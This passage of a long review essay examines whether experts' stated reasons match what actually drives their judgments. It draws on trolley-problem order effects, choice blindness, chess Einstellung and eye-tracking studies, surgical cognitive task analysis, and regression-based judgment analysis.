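The 2015 study was partly a reply. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they knew the trolley problem and the doctrine (77% did), whether they had held a stable opinion before the experiment (40%), and whether they considered themselves experts on these issues (20%). None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger effect among the ethicists may be due to chance. Participants told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case took about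 twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

This deals with most of Rini's explanations for the shifting verdicts. It is less convincing on whether philosophers know which of their opinions are stable, because a professional may be reluctant to admit in a survey that a view is unstable. Rini recommended a better test, which is to survey the same philosophers twice, record their confidence, and let them answer that they have no settled view.

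Horvath and Wiegmann later found a similar but less uniform pattern in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with wording or context meant to push answers up or down. Overall, the manipulations shifted both groups' answers. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not reliably so. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Whether the choice was described as saving the five or killing the fisherman affected only the laypeople's answers, although Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this result would not survive a correction for testing five scenarios.

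Horvath and Wiegmann note that they found nothing like the gap they would expect between experts and laypeople in chess or mathematics. This limits how far findings about philosophers apply to chess masters. A master can learn from a game's result that a move was mistaken, but a philosopher never gets such a result for a verdict on Push. A master's choice of move is therefore probably steadier than a philosopher's verdict, though the master's explanation of the move may be no more accurate.

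### Defending a choice one did not make

In the philosophers' experiments, a principle might have been a real reason for a judgment even though order also influenced it. A stated reason is less likely to be real in choice blindness experiments, because participants explain a choice they did not make.

In the original 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. People objected at the time on only 13% of these trials. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% of the swaps remained undetected even after the experiment ended. Some people explained their choice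 by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other face.

Researchers also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for choices they had really made. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the two sets did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. A listener therefore cannot rely on those qualities to tell whether an explanation is true, though this doesn't mean that people also invented their reasons for the real choices.

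The effect extends beyond faces. During a Swedish election campaign, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey. *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* (Scientific American) reports that 92% accepted and endorsed the altered answers. Other researchers have found choice blindness with tastes, smells, sounds and textures, and in legal, clinical and moral settings.

No published study seems to have tested experts making decisions in their own field. The nearest is *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, in which 100 people of mixed age and education detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. Participants' financial sophistication helped to predict detection, so knowledge of a subject may matter, but these were not professional investors choosing for clients. Among people who failed to report a swap, 62% of the explanations still matched their original preferences and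 only 20% implied a significant change, so many people apparently kept describing what they had originally wanted.

That raises the question of whether people were really blind to the swaps. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found various faces, then explained some of their ratings. The researchers had altered three of these ratings by three points on a ten-point scale, and people missed about 41% of the alterations. But when they were told of the deception and tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

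Some participants may have noticed the swap and not reported it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer crash partway through a face experiment and had an actor fix it, either confidently or helplessly. On the next swapped trial, 44% of people who had watched the helpless version reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had watched the confident one. The difference had faded by the last swap. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which detection was 33% under ordinary questioning and 80% when an interviewer guided people through the experience of choosing.

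The most direct challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between photographs and then saw either the picture they had chosen or the other one for five seconds, while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. After learning about the swaps, participants also identified some they had not mentioned earlier. The paper concludes that people often notice a swap but hesitate to report it.

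Wider pupils do not prove that someone was aware of the swap, since a person can react to something without consciously noticing it. Participants could also guess on the memory test, and some of the comparisons involve few people. Still, the traditional detection rates probably overstate how often people lose track of their choices. If Grassi and colleagues are right, some people gave reasons for a choice while knowing that it wasn't theirs. That would weaken the case against introspection but give more reason to doubt interviews, because it suggests that people will supply a suitable explanation just to avoid an awkward exchange with an experimenter.

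A chess master might well notice if an interviewer attributed the wrong move to them. That would show that they remembered their move, but not that they knew what had led them to choose it.

### People who knew how they had chosen

The best evidence that people do know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of movies, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

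The researchers estimated the true cue weights from the choices. In the standard model, a person scores each home on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, and adds the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.555, so the person should choose the first. A computer can search for the weights that best account for all 100 choices.

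Many people simplify their choices, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The standard model, which uses none of these shortcuts, fitted only 40% of participants. They argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone used the standard model.

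For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

The results surprised specialists. The team described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

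Most people could say roughly what mattered to them, but they were less accurate about how they had combined those factors when choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

### Comparing people with observers

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, accurate reports are evidence of introspection only if they are more accurate than an outsider's guesses. Someone who picked the larger home 90 times out of 100 can conclude from those choices that size mattered, much as a spectator could. In the remaining two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired each new observer with one of the original participants. The observer saw all of that person's choices and tried to work out the weights and method behind them, with a bonus for accuracy.

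The observers had the same record of choices and, on average, the same general knowledge about homes and movies. They lacked only what the original person knew from making the choices, so any advantage that person had would come from that knowledge. This is a tougher comparison than the one in Nisbett and Bellows's job-applicant experiment, where observers saw neither the folder nor a particular reader's ratings.

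The choosers were more accurate than the observers, whose correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. Their own averages were higher by 0.17 and 0.25. The choosers were also better at naming the method, though by a smaller margin, and they had received no bonus for accuracy.

So the choosers had some private source of information, but it need not have been introspection. A person may remember hating a cramped apartment and infer that size must have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this kind of private knowledge. Morris and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain the choosers' whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate about themselves, and observers were no more accurate about people of similar age and background. They accept that these findings don't rule out the explanation. They propose changing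 how people choose with a subtle visual cue that nobody could anticipate, and testing whether people can report the change.

### Why both sets of results can be true

The experiments' results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the experiments tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked participants how much weight they gave to nine attributes, which they had in front of them and had good reason to consider. The experiments on philosophers tested the effect of the order of the cases, which nobody regards as a reason. A person could report all nine weights perfectly without knowing that they favored whichever home was on the left, and questions about the weights would not reveal that bias.

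The conditions in the rental studies also favored accurate reports. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. Under those conditions, a person can adopt a rule such as "take the bigger one" and remember it. Ericsson and Simon would expect people to be able to report a rule they had consciously followed. The researchers warn that influences may be harder to report when the attributes are less explicit.

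Above all, participants did not have to come up with the attributes, because the table listed nine for each home and the questions used the same names. A chess position comes with no such list, so a master explaining a move has to pick out which of a very large number of possible features mattered and then put them into words. A master could fail at either step and still be excellent at ranking features from a list. Morris and colleagues did ask participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to what a master does, but they left those answers out of their analysis.

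This evidence justifies some trust in experts' reports of how they deliberately weighed one factor against another. If a master weighs king safety against an extra pawn and says that king safety counted for more, that report is probably better evidence than a bystander's guess. Shoppers' failure to notice the influence of a stocking's position is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the rental studies tested untrained members of the public, and the result gives little reason to believe that a master who says "outpost" has named what made a move come to mind in three seconds.

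Researchers could run a similar experiment on chess players. Masters would choose between many pairs of positions that differed in known ways, then rate how much each feature had counted. Equally strong players would try to infer the same ratings from the choices. A model of the masters' choices would need more than a simple sum of features, because the value of a knight on d5 depends on where the other pieces stand. Morris and colleagues assumed that attributes do not interact in this way. The researchers would also have to decide in advance which features to list. If they took the list from chess books, the masters might score well while relying partly on something no book mentions.

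## Chess players' reports compared with their eye movements and quick judgments

Researchers can check chess players' reports in two ways that the experiments on rental homes and moral dilemmas did not allow. They can use a camera to record which squares players look at while describing what they are looking for. They can also remove the position after a few seconds, before players have had time for the reasoning they might later give as an explanation. What researchers can learn from these checks depends partly on how masters find moves, and psychologists disagree about that.

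### Three accounts of chess intuition

Herbert Simon, who developed the theory of verbal reports with Ericsson, thought intuition was a form of recognition. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy compare his view with two others, one of them their own. In Simon's view, a master's short-term memory is as limited as a beginner's, but the master has stored a large number of chunks, small groups of pieces that often occur together. Many chunks are linked to possible moves. For instance, a player who sees a particular arrangement of pawns in front of the king might immediately recall a bishop sacrifice that they once had to work out slowly.

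Much of the evidence comes from memory experiments. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, masters can reconstruct nearly all of it, and they seem to remember it in groups of pieces, called chunks. When the pieces are placed at random, most of their advantage disappears. Critics objected that chunks were too small to carry useful concepts. They added that one position contains several chunks, which might suggest different moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses one.

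Gobet and Simon developed template theory partly to answer such objections. In this theory, a chunk that recurs often enough becomes a template with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The core might be the pawn structure of a common opening, and a slot might hold the location of a bishop. Storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so a master can take in a familiar kind of position quickly. A computer program that works this way learned its chunks and templates by scanning master games, and its simulated eye movements resembled those of human masters. A related program chose moves by counting each pattern it recognized as a vote. It played weakly, though it did better in positions that called for general judgment than in those that called for calculation.

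The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that a chess master's understanding has no parts, and that the master stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole". In their view, beginners follow rules that ignore the context, while experts in routine situations do what normally works, without following rules or making decisions.

Most of the brothers' evidence was anecdotal. They described an international master who played about evenly with a slightly weaker opponent while having to add up numbers. In reply, Gobet and Chassy cite a controlled experiment by Robbins and colleagues in which a distracting task made players choose substantially worse moves. They also note that stronger players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players. Masters could do this by recognizing small groups of pieces that occur by chance, but the result is hard to explain if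 they perceive only wholes.

In all three accounts, masters cannot observe their own recognition, so they cannot say how a position brought a move to mind. The accounts differ on whether "the knight has an outpost" could still accurately describe what the master recognized.

If Simon was right, the chunk that prompted the move has definite content, which an outsider might discover even though the master cannot. But that content may not match the word. In Gobet and Chassy's program, a chunk is a list of pieces on particular squares. A knight on d5 with a pawn on e4 would be one chunk, and a knight on c5 with a pawn on d4 another. "Outpost" would then be a label that players learn to apply to many different chunks, none of which contains the general idea.

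Experts' stated concepts are more likely to be accurate if template theory is right. Gobet and Chassy assume that people are conscious of what is in short-term memory, which can include a template. A master might therefore report accurately that a position was of a familiar type and that this type calls for a knight on d5. Gobet and Chassy also suggest that experts' memories connect positional concepts directly to plans, although their programs did not learn these connections. If the Dreyfus brothers were right, however, nothing in the master's understanding corresponds to the word "outpost", and a master who used it to explain the move would be going back to the kind of rule that beginners use.

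### What players say while choosing a move

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot collected the classic evidence on what chess players can report, in research first published in 1946. He showed players positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. They mostly named candidate moves, worked through the likely replies and judged the resulting positions. They seldom said why a move had occurred to them, which is what Ericsson and Simon's model would predict.

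De Groot found that players of every strength examined only a few of the possible moves, and that the best players quickly turned to good ones. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) add in *Intuition in chess* that very strong players rarely evaluate a position by going through explicit criteria such as king safety or control of the center. So a good part of a master's strength seems to lie in which moves come to mind, which is what the players said least about.

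The players may still have used concepts they did not mention, since people thinking aloud have no reason to mention what they take for granted. Gobet and Chassy cite de Groot's transcripts as evidence that strong players see positions in more abstract terms than the locations of pieces. De Groot's players also spent about three minutes on average familiarizing themselves with the position before they started examining particular moves, so his transcripts are a poor guide to what happens in the first three seconds.

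### Looking for a better move in the wrong place

Eye tracking can test what players say about where their search is going. The best-known experiments use the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect with water jugs in 1942. After practicing a method with several steps on earlier problems, people had to measure out 20 units of water using jugs that held 23, 49 and 3 units. Many used the practiced method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and missed 23 − 3.

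Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. They showed each player a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn from their coaches. White sacrifices the queen next to the enemy king, a rook has to capture it, and that rook then blocks the king's escape when a knight gives check. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit.

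Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a nearly identical position with one black bishop on a different square. The bishop now prevented the smothered mate, but the three-move mate still worked. The researchers also gave this second position to 24 weaker players to see how hard the three-move mate was to find without the smothered mate as a distraction.

| Skill level | Average Elo rating | Found the short mate when both were possible | Found the short mate when it was the only one |
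|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

The table shows that every player who had missed the short mate found it once the smothered mate was gone, so they were all capable of finding it. With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar idea lowered these players' performance by the equivalent of about three standard deviations in skill, or 600 points of Elo rating, a measure of chess strength computed from game results. A player rated 600 points below an opponent has almost no chance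 of winning a game. The groups were small (18% of the Masters is two people), but the researchers got similar results with other problems.

The think-aloud recordings show that every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one typically gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. Laziness alone doesn't explain their failure, since successful players typically needed 7 to 10 seconds.

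Other experts underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both mates to 12 of them and asked how many players would find the shorter one. They predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. If masters explain their moves from general beliefs, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies, this is a reason to doubt their explanations, because strong players' beliefs about what a master will notice were badly wrong here.

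*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reviews a later experiment in which the researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Nobody who saw the position with two mates found the short one, and all of them said that they had looked for a shorter mate after spotting the smothered one. But they kept looking back at f7, g8 and g5, which matter only for the smothered mate, and spent little time on b2, g7, h6 and h7, which matter only for the short mate. Players who saw the other position divided their attention about equally at first, then began to concentrate on the squares needed for the short mate shortly before they announced it.

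According to Bilalić and McLeod, the players' comments gave no insight into why they had failed. When the researchers told the players that the short mate had also been available in the first position, one refused to believe it, saying, "It is a different problem; it must be."

### Which parts of the reports were wrong

The players correctly reported that the smothered mate worked and that it was the first thing they noticed. They were probably also right that they intended to find a shorter mate, since they kept studying the board for several seconds after finding this one. But they were wrong to believe that their search had moved on to alternatives, and as a result they wrongly concluded that no shorter mate existed.

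This result fits Ericsson and Simon's theory fairly well. A candidate move passes through the player's attention, so the player can report it, but "I'm looking for something else" describes what the player is doing rather than expressing a thought. The result also fits template theory. In Gobet and Chassy's program, the largest pattern recognized so far determines which square the program looks at next. If human players work in a similar way, recognizing the smothered mate would keep drawing their eyes to the squares it involves, without their deciding to look there.

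This influence is worrying for stated concepts because the players did not notice it. If an interviewer had asked one of them why White should play the smothered mate, the answer "Because it is the shortest win" would have been sincere and sensible, but false. The player chose the smothered mate because it was familiar, and then failed to look properly at anything else.

Eye movements are an imperfect record of thought, though. Both mates begin with the same queen move, so a player has to imagine the position after that move to see where they differ, and may be looking at one square while thinking about another. Some of the critical squares are also next to each other, and strong players can take in more than the square they are looking at. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) asked players to detect whether a king was in check on a board of nine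 squares. Experts moved their eyes less often than weaker players and more often looked at points between the pieces. A Candidate Master looking at g8 may therefore have seen h7 too. Also, according to Bilalić and McLeod, only five players saw the position with two mates while the camera was running.

### When the familiar move is a mistake

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, dealt with several of these problems. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions where the familiar move was in one corner of the board and the best move was elsewhere. The players had up to three minutes to choose a move and did not think aloud. Eight other positions disguised the purpose of the experiment.

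In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the novices chose it. They kept looking at the corner of the board with that move, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. This result, from more players and a cleaner layout, supports the earlier finding.

In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts and few of the novices played it, and both groups gradually turned their attention elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players notice something is wrong when a move is bad, but have no reason to keep looking when it is good. If so, a familiar idea is most likely to mislead a master when it is good enough to work, which is also when the master can defend it most convincingly.

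The experiment also shows that eye movements are easy to misread. Some experts who found the best move kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to work out how that move would affect the pieces there. One had moved a knight to bring it toward the corner later. The total time a player spends looking at a region is not enough to distinguish this from being stuck on the familiar move. Counting separate glances helps, because the successful experts looked back more often but more briefly.

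The players' accounts matched their eye movements fairly well. After the experiment, Sheridan and Reingold showed them the positions again and asked what they had thought about the corner. Most said they had considered the familiar move first, which is consistent with how soon they looked at the corner, after an average of 0.4 seconds for experts and 0.7 seconds for novices. The nine experts who found the best move said they had ruled out checkmate in the corner before considering the move they chose, which matches how their eyes moved away from the corner. Of the eight experts who chose the familiar move, two still believed it led to checkmate, and most of the others thought it improved White's position.

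This is better evidence for players' reports than the earlier experiments provide, but it isn't conclusive. The players had the board in front of them again, with a dotted line around the corner. Like the students in Russo and colleagues' study, they may have been reconstructing their thoughts. A chess player could see an obvious attack in the corner and infer, usually correctly, that they must have considered it first.

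### Judging a position in five seconds

Quick recognition usually helps strong players, though it can mislead them, as the smothered mate shows. Gobet and Chassy cite research in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within 10 seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%.

Chassy and colleagues tested how well 63 chess players understand a whole position at a glance. The players ranged from Candidate Masters to eight players rated above 2700, a level only 39 people had reached at the time. Each player saw 56 positions for five seconds each. After each position, the player rated who was better on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured how many points each rating differed from a strong chess program's evaluation.

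Candidate Masters were wrong by an average of 1.58 points, Masters by 1.52, international players by 1.39 and world-class players by 1.17. Ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in players' accuracy, and stronger players did not take longer to answer, so skill makes a difference within seconds. However, the positions were spread evenly over the seven verdicts, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been wrong by an average of only 1.71 points. Compared with that, the Candidate Masters' quick judgments contained little information, and even the world-class players' were far from perfect.

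The experiment also tests the Dreyfus brothers' view that masters grasp a position as a whole. Chassy and colleagues argue that the number of pieces should not matter if this view is right, but should matter if masters build up their understanding from chunks. Players' average error was 1.50 points in positions with about 25 pieces and 1.31 in positions with about 16, which counts somewhat against the Dreyfus view. But crowded positions may be harder to judge by any method, and two of the researchers, Gobet and Chassy, had developed the theory that the result supports.

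Chess manuals advise readers to compare the two sides on criteria such as king safety, material, pawn structure and space. Chassy and colleagues think five seconds was too short for the players to do this. They calculate that just counting the pieces aloud would take longer, and they note that the manuals do not explain how to combine the criteria.

The speed of these judgments shows that players did not work through a checklist in words. The concepts may still have played a part, because a master might see that a king is exposed as quickly as other people see that a face is angry. The researchers asked players for a verdict but not for their reasons. Testing whether king safety influenced the quick judgments would take an experiment that varied the king's safety and little else.

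### What further thought adds

Masters usually have minutes rather than seconds to choose a move, and there is good evidence that they use that time. If they instead chose every move by recognition, their explanations would be unlikely to describe how they chose.

Chassy and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Moxley, Ericsson and others, in which players had five minutes to think about each position. The first move that stronger players named was already better than the one weaker players named. In complex positions, though, players at every level tended to find a better move by thinking longer. The quality of the first move they named accounted for 7.8% of the differences in players' skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%.

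Chassy and colleagues object that players in such experiments often study the position for a couple of minutes before they name any move, so the "first move" isn't pure intuition. This criticism is fair, but it also means that the experiment may underestimate how much deliberation contributes, because some may already have gone into the first move. According to research they cite, stronger players calculate more than weaker ones even in speed chess, and sometimes spend over a minute and a half on a single move.

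Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) compared players' first ideas with their considered choices more directly in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. They repeated an experiment in which Medvegy and others had tested 34 players, some of them grandmasters. Those players often kept their first move, and the moves they thought of later were worse. The new study tested 92 players who were weaker on average. For each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives, and another four minutes to calculate and make a final choice.

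These players kept their first move only 37% of the time, and it was not reliably better than the alternatives they listed afterwards. Stronger players listed more alternatives, although Raab and colleagues had expected them to list fewer. The researchers conclude that first ideas become dependable only at higher levels of skill. Gigerenzer's claim that a master's first idea is nearly always the best one looks too strong, given these results and the failures of Masters and Candidate Masters to find the three-move mate.

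Raab and colleagues also conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. On a scale where the best move earned 5 points, players averaged 2.3 under time pressure and 2.9 without it. In tactical positions, where precise calculation matters most, they averaged 2.2 under time pressure and 3.1 without it.

Ericsson and Simon would expect players who think aloud to report much of this deliberation accurately. But De Groot's players mostly reported moves and their consequences, not concepts like "outpost", so the accuracy of such reports gives only limited support to stated concepts.

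Chassy and colleagues also argue that recognition and calculation alternate throughout a player's thinking. Each time a master imagines a new position, another move to consider has to come to mind, and the master can't observe how that happens any better than at the start. Players may have some sense of this. Raab and colleagues asked them to rate the thinking behind their final moves from −4 (intuitive) to 4 (well thought through). After up to five minutes with each position, the average rating was −0.7, slightly toward intuitive.

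## What experts leave out when asked for their rules

People who want to pass an expert's skill on to a trainee or a computer usually start by asking the expert how they do it, which researchers call elicitation. This is a harder test of the expert's explanation than an interview about a single chess move, because someone then tries to work from the answers. Gaps in the answers show up when the trainee gets stuck or the program makes mistakes.

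An expert's account can leave out something the expert relies on, which would make stated concepts a partial target for AI representations. It can also name something that played no part in the expert's judgment, which would make stated concepts a wrong target. Most research on elicitation concerns omissions.

### Steps that surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the front of the neck. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

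The researchers then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for uncovering the decisions behind skilled work. When the experts described the operation freely, they mentioned 44% of the steps, only slightly more than the figures for teaching imply they had mentioned to their students (about 40%). When the interviewer prompted them, they reached 66%.

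Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) found similar gaps in an earlier study of colonoscopy, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three surgeons, all recognized in their department as outstanding teachers, and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of 26 essential steps and explained how to do 26% to 50% of them. They mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions.

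Sullivan and colleagues attribute these gaps to years of practice, as Ericsson and Simon would. This is plausible, but some omissions could have simpler explanations. The colonoscopy list includes checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might consider too obvious to mention. It also includes choosing between two kinds of snare, a decision that might not come up with every patient. Sullivan and colleagues tried to allow for deliberate omissions by asking the surgeons afterwards what they had left out, but people don't always remember what they took for granted.

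Each study had only three teachers, so the percentages are less precise than they look. In the colonoscopy study, the most thorough surgeon explained almost twice as many steps as the least thorough. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced different results, and that only one analyst conducted the interviews.

A more basic problem is that the "complete" lists also came from experts' words. Sullivan and colleagues built theirs from interviews with the same three surgeons, and the cricothyrotomy researchers built theirs partly from interviews with three others. If every surgeon relies on something that none can describe, such as how much an instrument resists, both lists would omit it and the true gaps would be larger. But a list pooled from several surgeons may also include steps that one of them never uses and is right to leave out.

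These studies are therefore weak evidence about tacit knowledge, since each item on the lists is something a surgeon was able to say. They do suggest that an expert's first account omits much of what the expert, or a colleague, could say under questioning. Some of the extra steps may be reconstructions, like those Russo and colleagues suspected when students could see the addition problem again. But if a chess master explains a move only by saying "outpost", we shouldn't assume that the master has nothing to add.

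### Estimating cue weights from decisions

Judgment analysis avoids using experts' words as the standard. A researcher shows an expert many cases described by the same cues, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and records a judgment of each. Regression, a statistical method, then estimates how much each cue counted. In its simplest form, it uses the same kind of weighted sum that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes:

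judgment ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is the case's score on one cue and each w is that cue's weight. The method finds the weights that bring this sum as close as possible to the expert's actual judgments, by minimizing the total of the squared differences. If the judgment tends to rise by 0.7 points when one cue rises by a point and the others stay the same, that cue's weight is 0.7. The cues have to vary separately. If every position with an exposed king also had bad pawns, no number of judgments could show which of the two the expert cared about.

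In this example with invented numbers, a chess master rates 100 positions for White. Someone has already scored each position from 0 to 10 on king safety, knight placement and pawn structure. The master says these features have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but regression on the ratings gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The master then has to choose between two new positions.

| Invented example | King safety | Knight placement | Pawn structure | Value using stated weights | Value using estimated weights |
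|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.25 | 6.60 |
| Position B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.55 | 5.80 |

With the stated weights, position A is worth 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.25, so the master should prefer position B, but the estimated weights predict that the master will prefer A. All three features the master named influence the ratings in this example, but a model trained to follow the master's account would still wrongly choose B.

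Estimated weights don't directly record thought either. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British family doctors, explains that the weights describe how judgments vary with the cues, but not how the judge gets from cues to judgment. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-knowledge compares two attempts to recover the judge's method, one statistical and one verbal. When the two disagree, either could be wrong. Both would be wrong if a chess master cared about the knight only when the king was safe, because no single weight can capture that.

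### How well judges know their own weights

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed the early research and concluded that judges have poor insight into how much weight they give each piece of information, or cue. According to Harries, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the importance of the few that matter most. In one experiment from that period, by Summers and colleagues, students judged the growth prospects of developing countries from four facts about each. Although 98% of the students said they had used all four facts, regressions of their judgments indicated that only 26% had. Part of this difference may arise because regression can fail to detect a cue with a small influence.

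John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed later work and called the 1971 conclusions "no longer justifiable, if they ever were." One of their examples is a 1975 experiment by Cook and Stewart, in which people judged applicants for financial aid from three facts and applicants for graduate school from seven. The weights people stated explained more of the variation in their judgments than equal weights did, but less than weights estimated by regression. For financial aid, stated weights explained 74%, equal weights 62% and regression weights 80%. For graduate school, the figures were 53%, 39% and 66%.

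The comparison with equal weights also shows why successful prediction is a lenient test. When cues are positively correlated, as they are if applicants who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, almost any set of weights will predict the judgments fairly well.

Correlating the stated weights with the estimated ones is not a strict test either. John and Edwards point out that weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although a judge using the first pair practically ignores one cue and a judge using the second treats both almost alike. In the invented chess example, the two sets of weights correlate at 0.85 but rank the positions differently. A high correlation can therefore hide the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described, making the weights too even. The same caution applies to the high correlations that Morris and colleagues found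 among people choosing homes.

Some evidence suggests that experience makes self-knowledge worse. John and Edwards describe a 1972 study by Slovic and others in which stockbrokers and students evaluated stocks using eight facts. The correlation between average stated and average estimated weights was 0.34 for the brokers and 0.79 for the students. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks and were still aware of the steps, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict this.

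The evidence is mixed, though. In Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), two stockbrokers rated stocks using 11 facts. According to John and Edwards, the brokers' stated weights closely matched one set of weights estimated from their ratings, but a different calculation from the same ratings gave a more uneven set. In a field study by Huber and colleagues, stated weights predicted job ratings slightly better for inexperienced job seekers than for experienced ones. Stated weights also predicted which job people eventually took better than a regression model of their earlier ratings did. They identified the right job for 10 of the 15 experienced job seekers, compared with seven for regression, and for eight of the inexperienced ones, compared with two.

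Harries's research is more relevant to experts because it tested practicing doctors on the kind of decision they make at work. They judged how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to hypothetical patients described by 12 or 13 facts. On average, only four of the facts influenced a doctor's judgments. For cholesterol and migraine drugs, the weights doctors said they gave the facts had an average correlation of roughly 0.65 to 0.70 with the weights estimated from their judgments, but doctors overrated the influence of certain facts. Harries tested whether too simple a regression had produced this pattern and concluded that it had not.

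The doctors also agreed with each other more in their stated weights than in their estimated weights. We would expect this if doctors explain their decisions using what they learned from the same textbooks, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies.

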